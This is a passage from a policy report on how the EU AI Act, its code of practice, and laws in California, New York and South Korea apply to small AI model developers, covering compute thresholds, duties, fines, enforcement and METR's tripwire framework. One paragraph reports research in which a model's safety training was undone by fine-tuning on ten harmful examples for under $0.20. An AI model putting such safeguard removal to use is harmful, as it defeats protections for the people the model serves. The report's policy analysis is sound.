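| 1 trillion, of which 32 billion active | 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 2.9 × 10^24 | General-purpose |

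All four examples assume 15 trillion training tokens. With that much data, a dense model crosses 10^23 at about 1.1 billion parameters and 10^25 at about 111 billion. Nearly any language model a startup trains from scratch to sell will therefore be classed as general-purpose. The trillion-parameter model takes less than half the training compute of the dense 70-billion one, although it may well be more capable.

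A developer can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With Nvidia's H100 chips at 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's examples, 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 chip-hours and 10^25 takes about 5.6 million. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, reaching the lower threshold costs roughly $112,000 and reaching the higher one $11 million. Real utilisation is often lower, and the final training run is only part of a model's cost. But a company like Arcee, which spent about $20 million on all its 2025 models, could reach the systemic-risk tier if it put most of a budget that size into one run.

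A developer can challenge the presumption by sending evidence with its notification, such as benchmark scores, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the argument should get easier to make as the leading models improve. A company that trains a dense 400-billion-parameter model well behind the leaders would have a reasonable case, and it could support much of it with tests it would run anyway. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, and it must meet all the duties until the Commission accepts its challenge.

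A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still belongs in the higher tier if it matches the most advanced models, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. But such models are harder for the Commission to spot, because a developer only has to notify it if the model passes the compute threshold or if the developer has substantially modified a systemic-risk model. If a small team reached the frontier through clever training on little compute, the Commission might have to find out some other way.

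### When modifying a model makes a company a provider

Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not become its provider. The Commission treats a company as the provider if its modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A company that fine-tunes the dense 70-billion-parameter model from the table on 2 billion tokens of legal documents uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9), or 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The limit is a third of the original model's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.1 × 10^24, so the company has used about 0.04% of the compute that would make it a provider. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the limit. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently do so, and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

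If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP for an original outside the systemic-risk tier, and is a third of 10^25 FLOP for one inside it. The company in the example would reach the lower limit after about 79 billion tokens, a plausible amount for a serious adaptation. A downstream startup can therefore become a provider because the original developer didn't disclose its compute.

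A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties.

The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who must document a model, since someone who has barely changed it has little to document, but it is a poor measure of danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A startup could do the same to an open-weight model, deliberately or by accident, and remain far below the threshold at which the Act would require it to check.

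### What each tier requires

Article 53 of the Act covers every general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds the duties for systemic-risk models.

| Duty | General-purpose | General-purpose, open-source | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
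| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure from attack | No | No | Yes |

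The technical documentation must describe how the developer tested the model and what it found. A developer in the lower tier doesn't have to run any particular test, so one that never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons has no result to report. Providers in either tier can use the EU's code of practice to show that they meet their duties, or explain to the AI Office how they meet them by other means.

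The open-source exemption is narrower than many developers might expect. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A developer loses the exemption if the licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large users to buy a separate licence. A developer also loses it by offering the model only through its own paid website.

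A developer may charge for optional support or premium versions as long as the model itself stays free. The licence may also restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A small company that gives its weights to researchers for free but charges businesses for them has to meet every duty in the first column, even though this is an obvious way to fund open models.

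These duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, and the Commission won't require them to retrain a model if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. It also promised to give "particular consideration" to companies placing their first systemic-risk model on the market.

The Digital Omnibus did not change this timetable. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes the rules for general-purpose models as untouched, and CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the main obligations generally unchanged. The Omnibus instead gives companies more time to comply with the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools. A startup that trains a model and sells a hiring product may therefore have more time to bring the product into compliance, but not the model.

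### Fines, and the missing relief for small companies

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Maximum if the lower figure applied |
|---|---|---|---|
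| €10m | €15m | 150% | €0.3m |
| €50m | €15m | 30% | €1.5m |
| €150m | €15m | 10% | €4.5m |
| €500m | €15m | 3% | €15m |
| €5bn | €150m | 3% | €15m |

The hypothetical in the last column does apply in other parts of the Act. Under Article 99, which covers AI systems, the maximum fine for an SME is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes a plan to extend that relief to small mid-caps, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final Omnibus gave small mid-caps several of the measures already available to SMEs.

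Fines on model providers come under Article 101, which had no lower cap for SMEs in the original Act. The Omnibus does not seem to have added one. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), which describes the powers in force from 2 August, still gives the maximum as the higher of the two figures. A small company that publishes a language model therefore seems to lack the lower cap that protects a small company selling a hiring tool.

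Fines may be lower than the maximum, because the Commission must set them in proportion to the breach and may count commitments made under the code of practice in a company's favour. The Act's preamble also calls for simpler ways for SMEs to comply. A fine of 150% of turnover for a late training-data summary would be hard to defend in court. But a small company has to plan without knowing how lenient the Commission will be, and even the chance of a large fine may worry its investors.

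### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The unit responsible had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

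Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. His firm represents model providers in the EU, and he describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In his view, the AI Office now expects developers to have worked out which tier they are in, prepared their documents, appointed a representative if they need one, and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

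The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, and said the Commission had left out some leading developers because it was already in close contact with them.

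The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, chosen because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. A developer that ignores a formal request risks a second one, and then a fine for failing to reply.

A small developer is much more likely to be in the copyright group. Its first contact with the regulator will probably be about a missing form, which it can cheaply fill in. The AI Office can also learn about small companies through its whistleblower tool and through a channel for businesses to complain about the developer of a model they build on (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). An unhappy customer can therefore start a case against a developer the AI Office had never noticed.

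Since then the Commission has concentrated on the largest labs. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups urge the EU to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own compute and test results, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

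Draft EU procedural rules from October would make a long investigation expensive for a small company. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers, whom Google already has on call but a startup would have to hire.

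### Size limits in California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that level, so none of the models in the earlier table would. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other retraining. A company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model isn't covered, because coverage depends on the compute a developer itself uses or intends to use.

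Above that threshold, SB 53 separates developers by revenue. Every "frontier developer" must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

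The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, including replacing the compute-spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

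South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10^26 FLOP as its threshold for safety duties, alongside criteria for how advanced and how risky the system is. A developer above the threshold, regardless of its revenue, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to respond to incidents. Foreign firms must appoint a Korean representative if they pass any of several size limits, such as a million daily users in the country. Most Korean startups will notice other parts of the law first, such as the duty to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.

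| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Company size limit | Main safety duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose | 10^23 (indicative) | None | None specific to severe risks | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Evaluate, mitigate, report and secure | The same |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500m revenue | Publish and follow a framework | $1m per violation |
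| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500m revenue | Publish and follow a framework | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, with other criteria | None for the safety duty | Assess and reduce risks, respond to incidents | 30m won (about $20,000) |

The US federal government has tried to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a draft federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

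States were still making new rules in September 2026, when Huxiu pointed to an Illinois measure that covers developing a model as well as releasing it. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. This probably makes a sweeping federal override of state laws less likely. Most small developers are little affected either way, because their models are well below California's and New York's thresholds.

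### Whether the law should exempt developers by size

One argument for exempting small developers is that compliance costs are largely fixed. A company needs roughly the same documents, legal advice and tests for a model that earns €1 million as for one that earns €1 billion. Imposing the same duties on both favors the large companies whose models are the main reason for the law. Enforcement capacity is also limited. A unit of 36 people can't examine hundreds of general-purpose models closely, and reviewing weak models leaves it less time for the most capable ones.

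Supporters of exempting small developers can also argue that a model behind the frontier adds little danger beyond that of models anyone can already download. This is the strongest reason for an exemption, but it depends on how capable the model is rather than how many people the company employs.

The argument against lighter rules for small developers is that their models could be just as dangerous. A biological weapon designed with a startup's model would kill as many people as one designed with Google's, and small companies can get close to the frontier by fine-tuning or distilling stronger models. If a small developer publishes its weights, the Commission can order it to stop distributing the model but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

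Revenue is a particularly poor basis for an exemption. Under the same assumptions as before, the computing for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million. Discovery Loop, the startup that had raised $1.2 billion with 43 staff, could pay for one with less than a tenth of its capital. As long as its revenue stayed under $500 million, SB 53 would not require it to publish a safety framework, even for a frontier model. New York's original limit on compute spending would have covered the company. The revenue limit exempts companies that could not afford to comply, but also some that could easily afford it.

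Compute is a better filter because it at least measures something about the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using it as a first step to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide what safeguards a model needs. Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker led the research lab at Cohere at the time, and the company stood to benefit from doubts about regulation, but the argument has held up well.

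Bengio and colleagues describe a trend of gains coming from techniques applied after the initial training. The more a model's ability depends on computing for longer before it answers, the less useful its total training compute is as a guide to what it can do. Distillation has a similar effect, because the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the parent model.

Suppose a developer used better training methods to match the best models in the world with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The result would not be a "frontier model" under California law. If the developer had never used more compute to train a model, California would not require it to have a safety framework, whatever its revenue. The EU would still presume that the model posed systemic risk, but not if the developer had used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

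A lower threshold would cover more models like this, but it would also cover weaker ones and would need frequent revision as training methods improve. SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year. The EU's approach is more flexible, since a developer can show that a large model is not dangerous enough for the higher tier, and the Commission can designate a small one that is. That power is useful only if the Commission knows what small models can do, and the Act doesn't require developers of small models to find out what their models can do.

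Paperwork, deadlines and fines could reasonably scale with company size, and the EU should start by giving small and mid-sized model providers the same relief from fines as other SMEs. But whatever its revenue, a developer whose model approaches the best open-weight ones should have to run a short set of dangerous-capability tests and report the scores. The tests would cost far less than the full duties of the systemic-risk tier, and developers with clearly weaker models could skip them.

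## What the EU code of practice asks of small signatories

The AI Act sets out a developer's duties in general terms. It requires documentation, for example, but gives no deadline for answering a customer's questions about the model. The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose whether to sign, supplies such details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which had more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission.

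The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the official text, which has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. According to the European think tank interface, open-source developers are exempt from the Transparency chapter unless their model carries systemic risk, but not from the Copyright chapter. Most small developers therefore need two chapters, and some open-source developers need only the Copyright chapter.

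### Documenting the model

A company of 30 people that releases the dense 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute table must have its documentation ready on the day of release. The code provides a Model Documentation Form, though a company may use its own format. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's main headings, none of which covers tests for dangerous capabilities: licensing and distribution, the model's identity, its technical specifications, intended uses, what it needs to run inside other products, how the developer trained it, the training data, and the energy and computing power used.

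The developer doesn't send the form to anyone by default. Each item is marked for downstream companies (those building products on the model), for the AI Office or for national authorities. The AI Office must request its items, state the legal basis and purpose, and keep the answers confidential. The developer must publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream companies can make requests.

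Downstream companies are entitled to the items on the form that are marked for them. If a company building a hiring tool needs more information to understand the model's limits or to meet its own legal duties, the developer must provide it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, but can still protect trade secrets. A small team could avoid many of these requests by publishing the downstream part of the form, which the code encourages but doesn't require.

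The developer must update the documentation when the model changes and keep the earlier versions until ten years after release. Many startups won't last that long, and the code has no rule for a company that closes. Storing the files costs almost nothing. Recording data sources and computing power during training is harder, and a small team that doesn't do it then may struggle to reconstruct them a year later.

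### Copyright and the training-data summary

The company also needs a single document that sets out its copyright policy, and it must assign responsibility for carrying the policy out. If it collects training data from the web, its crawlers must respect paywalls and follow robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may not collect from a website. They must also skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. The company must publish information about its crawlers and let copyright holders sign up for automatic notice of changes.

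These rules cover crawlers that a company runs or has someone run on its behalf. A small developer that trains only on ready-made datasets has little to do under them, although copyright law still applies to the data. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) criticises the focus on crawling because developers also get data in other ways, including from their own users.

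Two further measures apply regardless of how the company got its data. First, it must take proportionate technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and it must forbid infringing uses in its terms or, if the model is open source, can instead warn users in the documentation. Second, it must give copyright holders a contact point and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time. The chapter's preamble says that proportionate measures should take account of a provider's size, but it gives no numbers.

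A company that signs the code must still publish a summary of its training data, which the Act requires separately. It has to use the AI Office's template for the summary, but can reuse some of what it wrote in the documentation form.

### The ten safety commitments

The Safety and Security chapter is far longer and more demanding. Only three of its ten commitments include relief specifically for smaller companies.

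| Commitment | What the signatory must do | Relief for SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a safety framework, review it at least yearly and give the AI Office an unredacted copy | None |
| 2. Risk identification | Consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for other risks | None |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release | May ask the AI Office for help with external evaluators |
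| 4. Risk acceptance | Set measurable risk tiers and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | None |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Add safeguards that hold up against attempts to defeat them | None |
| 6. Security | Protect the model from theft, unless a more capable one is already free to download | None |
| 7. Model Reports | Explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable | May give less detail |
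| 8. Responsibilities | Assign people to own, monitor and oversee the risks | May use a simpler structure |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track incidents and report them by fixed deadlines | None |
| 10. Records and publication | Keep records for ten years and publish summaries where necessary | None |

The framework in the first commitment resembles those that frontier labs publish, with risk tiers and planned safeguards for each. The company must also include an estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Such forecasts are not among the nine components that METR found recurring in published frameworks.

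A signatory must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. The Act allows two weeks for the notification, so it has at most six weeks to finish the framework after learning that its model will cross the compute threshold. A small company planning a training run near 10^25 FLOP should write the framework before training starts.

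### What a shorter Model Report saves

The chapter's preamble calls for simplified compliance for SMEs and SMCs where proportionate, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. But the commitments contain no such exemption. The closest provision lets smaller companies include less detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints".

A full report must describe the model, justify in detail why its risks are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also describe the developer's safeguards and their limitations, attach any available outside evaluations, and outline planned development of the model over the next six months. Developers must generally update the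 reports on their most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed.

A small company can shorten these entries but can't omit any of them. The rule doesn't reduce the testing the report depends on, so the company saves writing time but still pays for the most expensive work. Permission to shorten the entries depends on a company's capacity as well as its legal class. Discovery Loop, for example, would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford a full report.

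The code doesn't say which details a company may drop. A company can sensibly cut detail from the general description and the six-month outlook, but the AI Office would need the test results, the samples and the conditions for failure in order to dispute the company's conclusion.

A company normally sends its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version first. Torchio and Goodger argue that this is too late, because regulators may learn of a new danger only once the model is on the market. They want companies to share interim reports before release. The delay matters even more for an open-weight model, because it can't be recalled after release.

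### When the public sees nothing

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They do not have to publish a Model Report summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that adds no material risk over an already accepted model. A company whose models all qualify does not have to publish a framework summary either.

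The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) concludes that these limits significantly reduce public scrutiny of developers' safety practices. The reduction is probably greatest for smaller developers, because their models are more likely to trail one that the AI Office has already reviewed, and because journalists and researchers already give them less attention. A small company with a systemic-risk model could follow the code fully without customers or independent researchers seeing its thresholds or test results.

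The exemption from publishing a summary saves staff time, and readers have less to worry about when a model adds no new risk. But outsiders can't check whether the company was right to call its model similarly safe, because the justification is in the unpublished report. A company that has already written a framework for the AI Office could remove the sensitive parts and publish the rest with little extra work.

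### Who has signed

The Commission's latest available list names 21 companies that have signed the code, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission doesn't give their sizes. The rough grouping below is based on each company's size as a model developer and doesn't show which ones legally count as SMEs or SMCs.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs and the largest technology companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (safety chapter only) |
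| Large companies in other businesses that are small as model developers | Fastweb, ServiceNow |
| **Small and mid-sized developers** | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, WRITER |

More than half of the code's signatories are small and mid-sized developers. Cohere has signed, but Magic, G42 and Naver have not. Mistral has signed, although it missed its Seoul deadline for a safety framework. No Chinese developer has signed, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

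The list of signatories has changed without much explanation. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, and an earlier copy of the European Commission's list had 28 names plus xAI. Eight of those names, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Virtuo Turing, have since disappeared, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they didn't provide general-purpose models, but a customer who relied on one of those signatures can't tell from the list why it is gone.

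News reports sometimes give a much larger number of signatories. The more than 180 in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a separate code on transparency requirements such as labelling AI-generated content.

### Signing without a systemic-risk model

To join the code, a company's senior executive signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, and the company can withdraw at any time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that a company with no systemic-risk model, and no plan to build one, may choose whether to sign the safety chapter. If it does, it must specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

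For most small companies, signing the code means promising to keep documentation and respect copyright, and need not involve any promise about severe risks. Apart from xAI's entry, the public list doesn't show which chapters a company has signed, so a buyer could easily mistake a small developer's signature for a safety pledge. Each small developer that signs should state on its own website which chapters it follows and for which models.

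For a small company, signing the safety chapter voluntarily would be a serious promise, but probably a poor use of money. The company would have to do state-of-the-art testing on a model that may pose little risk. It is also unclear what would happen if the company broke the promise, because the Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, and the Act places no systemic-risk duties on developers of such a model. A shorter framework that the company wrote for its own models would be easier to keep.

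The other two chapters offer small companies more. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, so a small company that signs knows what the regulator will check. Signatories have also formed a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to coordinate how they apply the code. It first met in January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The task force gives small companies a chance to influence the guidance, if they can spare someone to attend.

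Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the code itself, although CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity". The AI Office promised not to penalise signatories that were still putting the code into practice during its first year, but that leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

### Complying without signing

The Commission expects a company that doesn't sign to report what it has done to meet its legal duties and explain why that is enough, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

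The code therefore becomes the standard even for companies that don't sign it. For a small developer without specialist lawyers, filling in the code's ready-made form is usually cheaper than designing and defending an alternative. Not signing makes most sense for an open-source developer, which has to provide only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. It can also suit a company that objects to one chapter. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show that it complies on transparency and copyright in some other way.

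The Commission insists that the code adds no duties beyond the Act, but Torchio and Goodger report that some experts think the code stretches the Act's principles. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due in 2027 at the latest. Signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version.

### The complaint that proportionality stays abstract

Under drafting principles from November 2024, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), measures should take account of a provider's size, and SMEs and startups should have simplified options. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, argued that the third draft fell short of this. It objected most to a rule that model evaluations should meet a standard comparable to that of leading scientific journals or machine-learning conferences. A small company could depart from that standard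 only by notifying the AI Office and negotiating an alternative, and the draft gave no examples of what the Office would accept.

The final text drops the comparison with journals but also the negotiated exception. Evaluations must still be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, whatever the company's size. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations, and the Office "may" provide it. ACT's complaint therefore still has force, although it was about an earlier draft.

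The experts who led the work on the safety chapter thought few small companies should need it at all. In a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the text by one of those experts, they write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover far more, citing estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to give developers a fast way to contest it.

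This defence of the text is reasonable as long as the Commission acts on the advice. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, so a small company that trains a large but unremarkable model has to follow rules written with OpenAI and Google in mind until it successfully challenges the presumption.

Small companies have received some of the practical help they wanted. ACT | The App Association (2024) asked for templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. The code has a template for documentation but none for risk assessment, though METR's example framework partly fills that gap. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility under the eighth commitment.

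### What compliance might cost

The most detailed available estimate of compliance costs predates the code. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The Future Society, a nonprofit, published the analysis during the final negotiations on the Act and used it to argue for stricter rules. The estimate was based on a European Parliament draft that required evaluations, documentation and a quality management system from every developer of such a model.

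The researchers made what they call back-of-the-envelope calculations from public data, interviews with experts and costs in other regulated industries. For internal evaluations of a 10^24 FLOP model, they assumed five extra staff working for three months on San Francisco salaries. They assumed the work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute.

| Cost item | Model of 10^24 FLOP | Model of 10^25 FLOP | Does the final Act require it below the systemic-risk tier? |
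|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | about €483,000 | No |
| External evaluations | about €101,000 | about €138,000 | No |
| Technical documentation | about €30,000 | about €30,000 | Yes, unless open-source |
| Quality management system | about €330,000 | about €330,000 | No |
| Total | about €824,000 | about €981,000 | |

The percentages are small because the assumed investment is large. The Future Society assumed that the developer of even a 10^24 FLOP model buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff, a figure based on half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. The same €824,000 would be 4% to 5% of what Arcee spent on all its 2025 models, and 41% of the cost of a €2 million model.

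But most small developers would not have to pay that much under the final law. Of the items in the table, they must provide only the documentation, which would cost about €30,000. The Future Society took that figure from a Commission estimate for high-risk AI systems, so it is a rough guide at best. It also excludes the copyright policy and the training-data summary, which the study did not price separately. Even if those doubled the cost, an ordinary provider would pay less than a tenth of the study's total.

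For a small company that does cross 10^25 FLOP, the full estimate of €981,000 would add roughly a tenth to the $11 million computing cost worked out earlier. The real figure could be lower if the company pays European salaries, which are a third to a half of San Francisco's, according to the study. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out the code's security measures, incident reporting and monitoring after release.

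## How a developer shows that its model is below the danger level

The Future Society estimates that testing a model near the systemic-risk threshold costs more than €600,000. A small developer can put off most of that expense for as long as it can show cheaply that its model is too weak to be dangerous. It usually does this with a tripwire, which is a set of inexpensive tests with a written score limit for each. If a model exceeds any of those limits, the developer has to start a full programme of dangerous-capability tests, safeguards and security. Until then, it only repeats the inexpensive tests.

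Frontier labs also use simple checks to decide when a model needs full testing. According to a rule that METR quotes, Microsoft runs a quick assessment at least every six months and looks deeper only if a model shows frontier capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods), or once six months of improvements had accumulated. These companies expect to run the full tests regularly, but a small developer may hope never to reach them, so the scores it writes into its framework matter more than almost anything else there.

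### METR's pre-frontier template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers in this position, with blanks for the company to fill in. It calls the cheap stage "Pre-Frontier Measures" and the expensive one "Frontier Measures". A company stays in the cheap stage only while three things are true of its models:

- They score below a general capability threshold, which shows that they are behind the frontier of, for example, early 2024.
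- They score below a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds on tests related to biology, hacking and AI research.
- The company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

For the general threshold, METR suggests four well-known benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The model must score below the company's chosen figure on each one. Averaging the scores would be a worse rule, because a low score on one benchmark could hide a high score on another. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason, was much better at mathematics than the older GPT-4o but scored 7.6% on SimpleQA, compared with GPT-4o's 39.0%.

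The pre-hazard tests are closer to the dangers themselves. METR leaves the thresholds blank but lists scores to set them against.

| Risk | Test | What the model has to do | Human experts | Reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures | 79% | o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Biology | BioLP-Bench | Find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail | 38.4% (average) | o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
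| Hacking | eyeballvul | Find security flaws in real software | None given | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Solve recent programming-contest problems | None given | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The eyeballvul figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

METR advises setting the thresholds well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models. On BioLP-Bench, that might mean 15%. A model with that score misses the mistake in about six out of seven procedures, so it would be a poor guide for a novice whose experiments keep failing. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence of safety. A high score is harder to interpret, since a model that can repair a harmless procedure may still be little help with a weapon. This makes the benchmark suitable as a tripwire,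 where a high score only prompts a closer look.

The reference scores for models on ProtocolQA use the most common answer in 32 attempts, while those on BioLP-Bench use single attempts. If a company set its ProtocolQA threshold from the table but tested its own model with one attempt per question, the model would more easily score below the threshold. METR allows techniques such as taking the most common answer "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. Publishing the number of attempts next to each score would fix most of this problem without extra testing.

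The condition on biological data has no score, and METR notes that biological design tools may need measures the template doesn't cover. A developer of specialised biology models therefore can't use the less demanding stage, however small its models are.

METR also asks the company to estimate how much training compute would take a model over each threshold. The company does this by measuring how its models' test scores rise with compute, a relationship called a scaling law. If it knows that its next training run will probably cross a threshold, it can arrange the full tests in advance.

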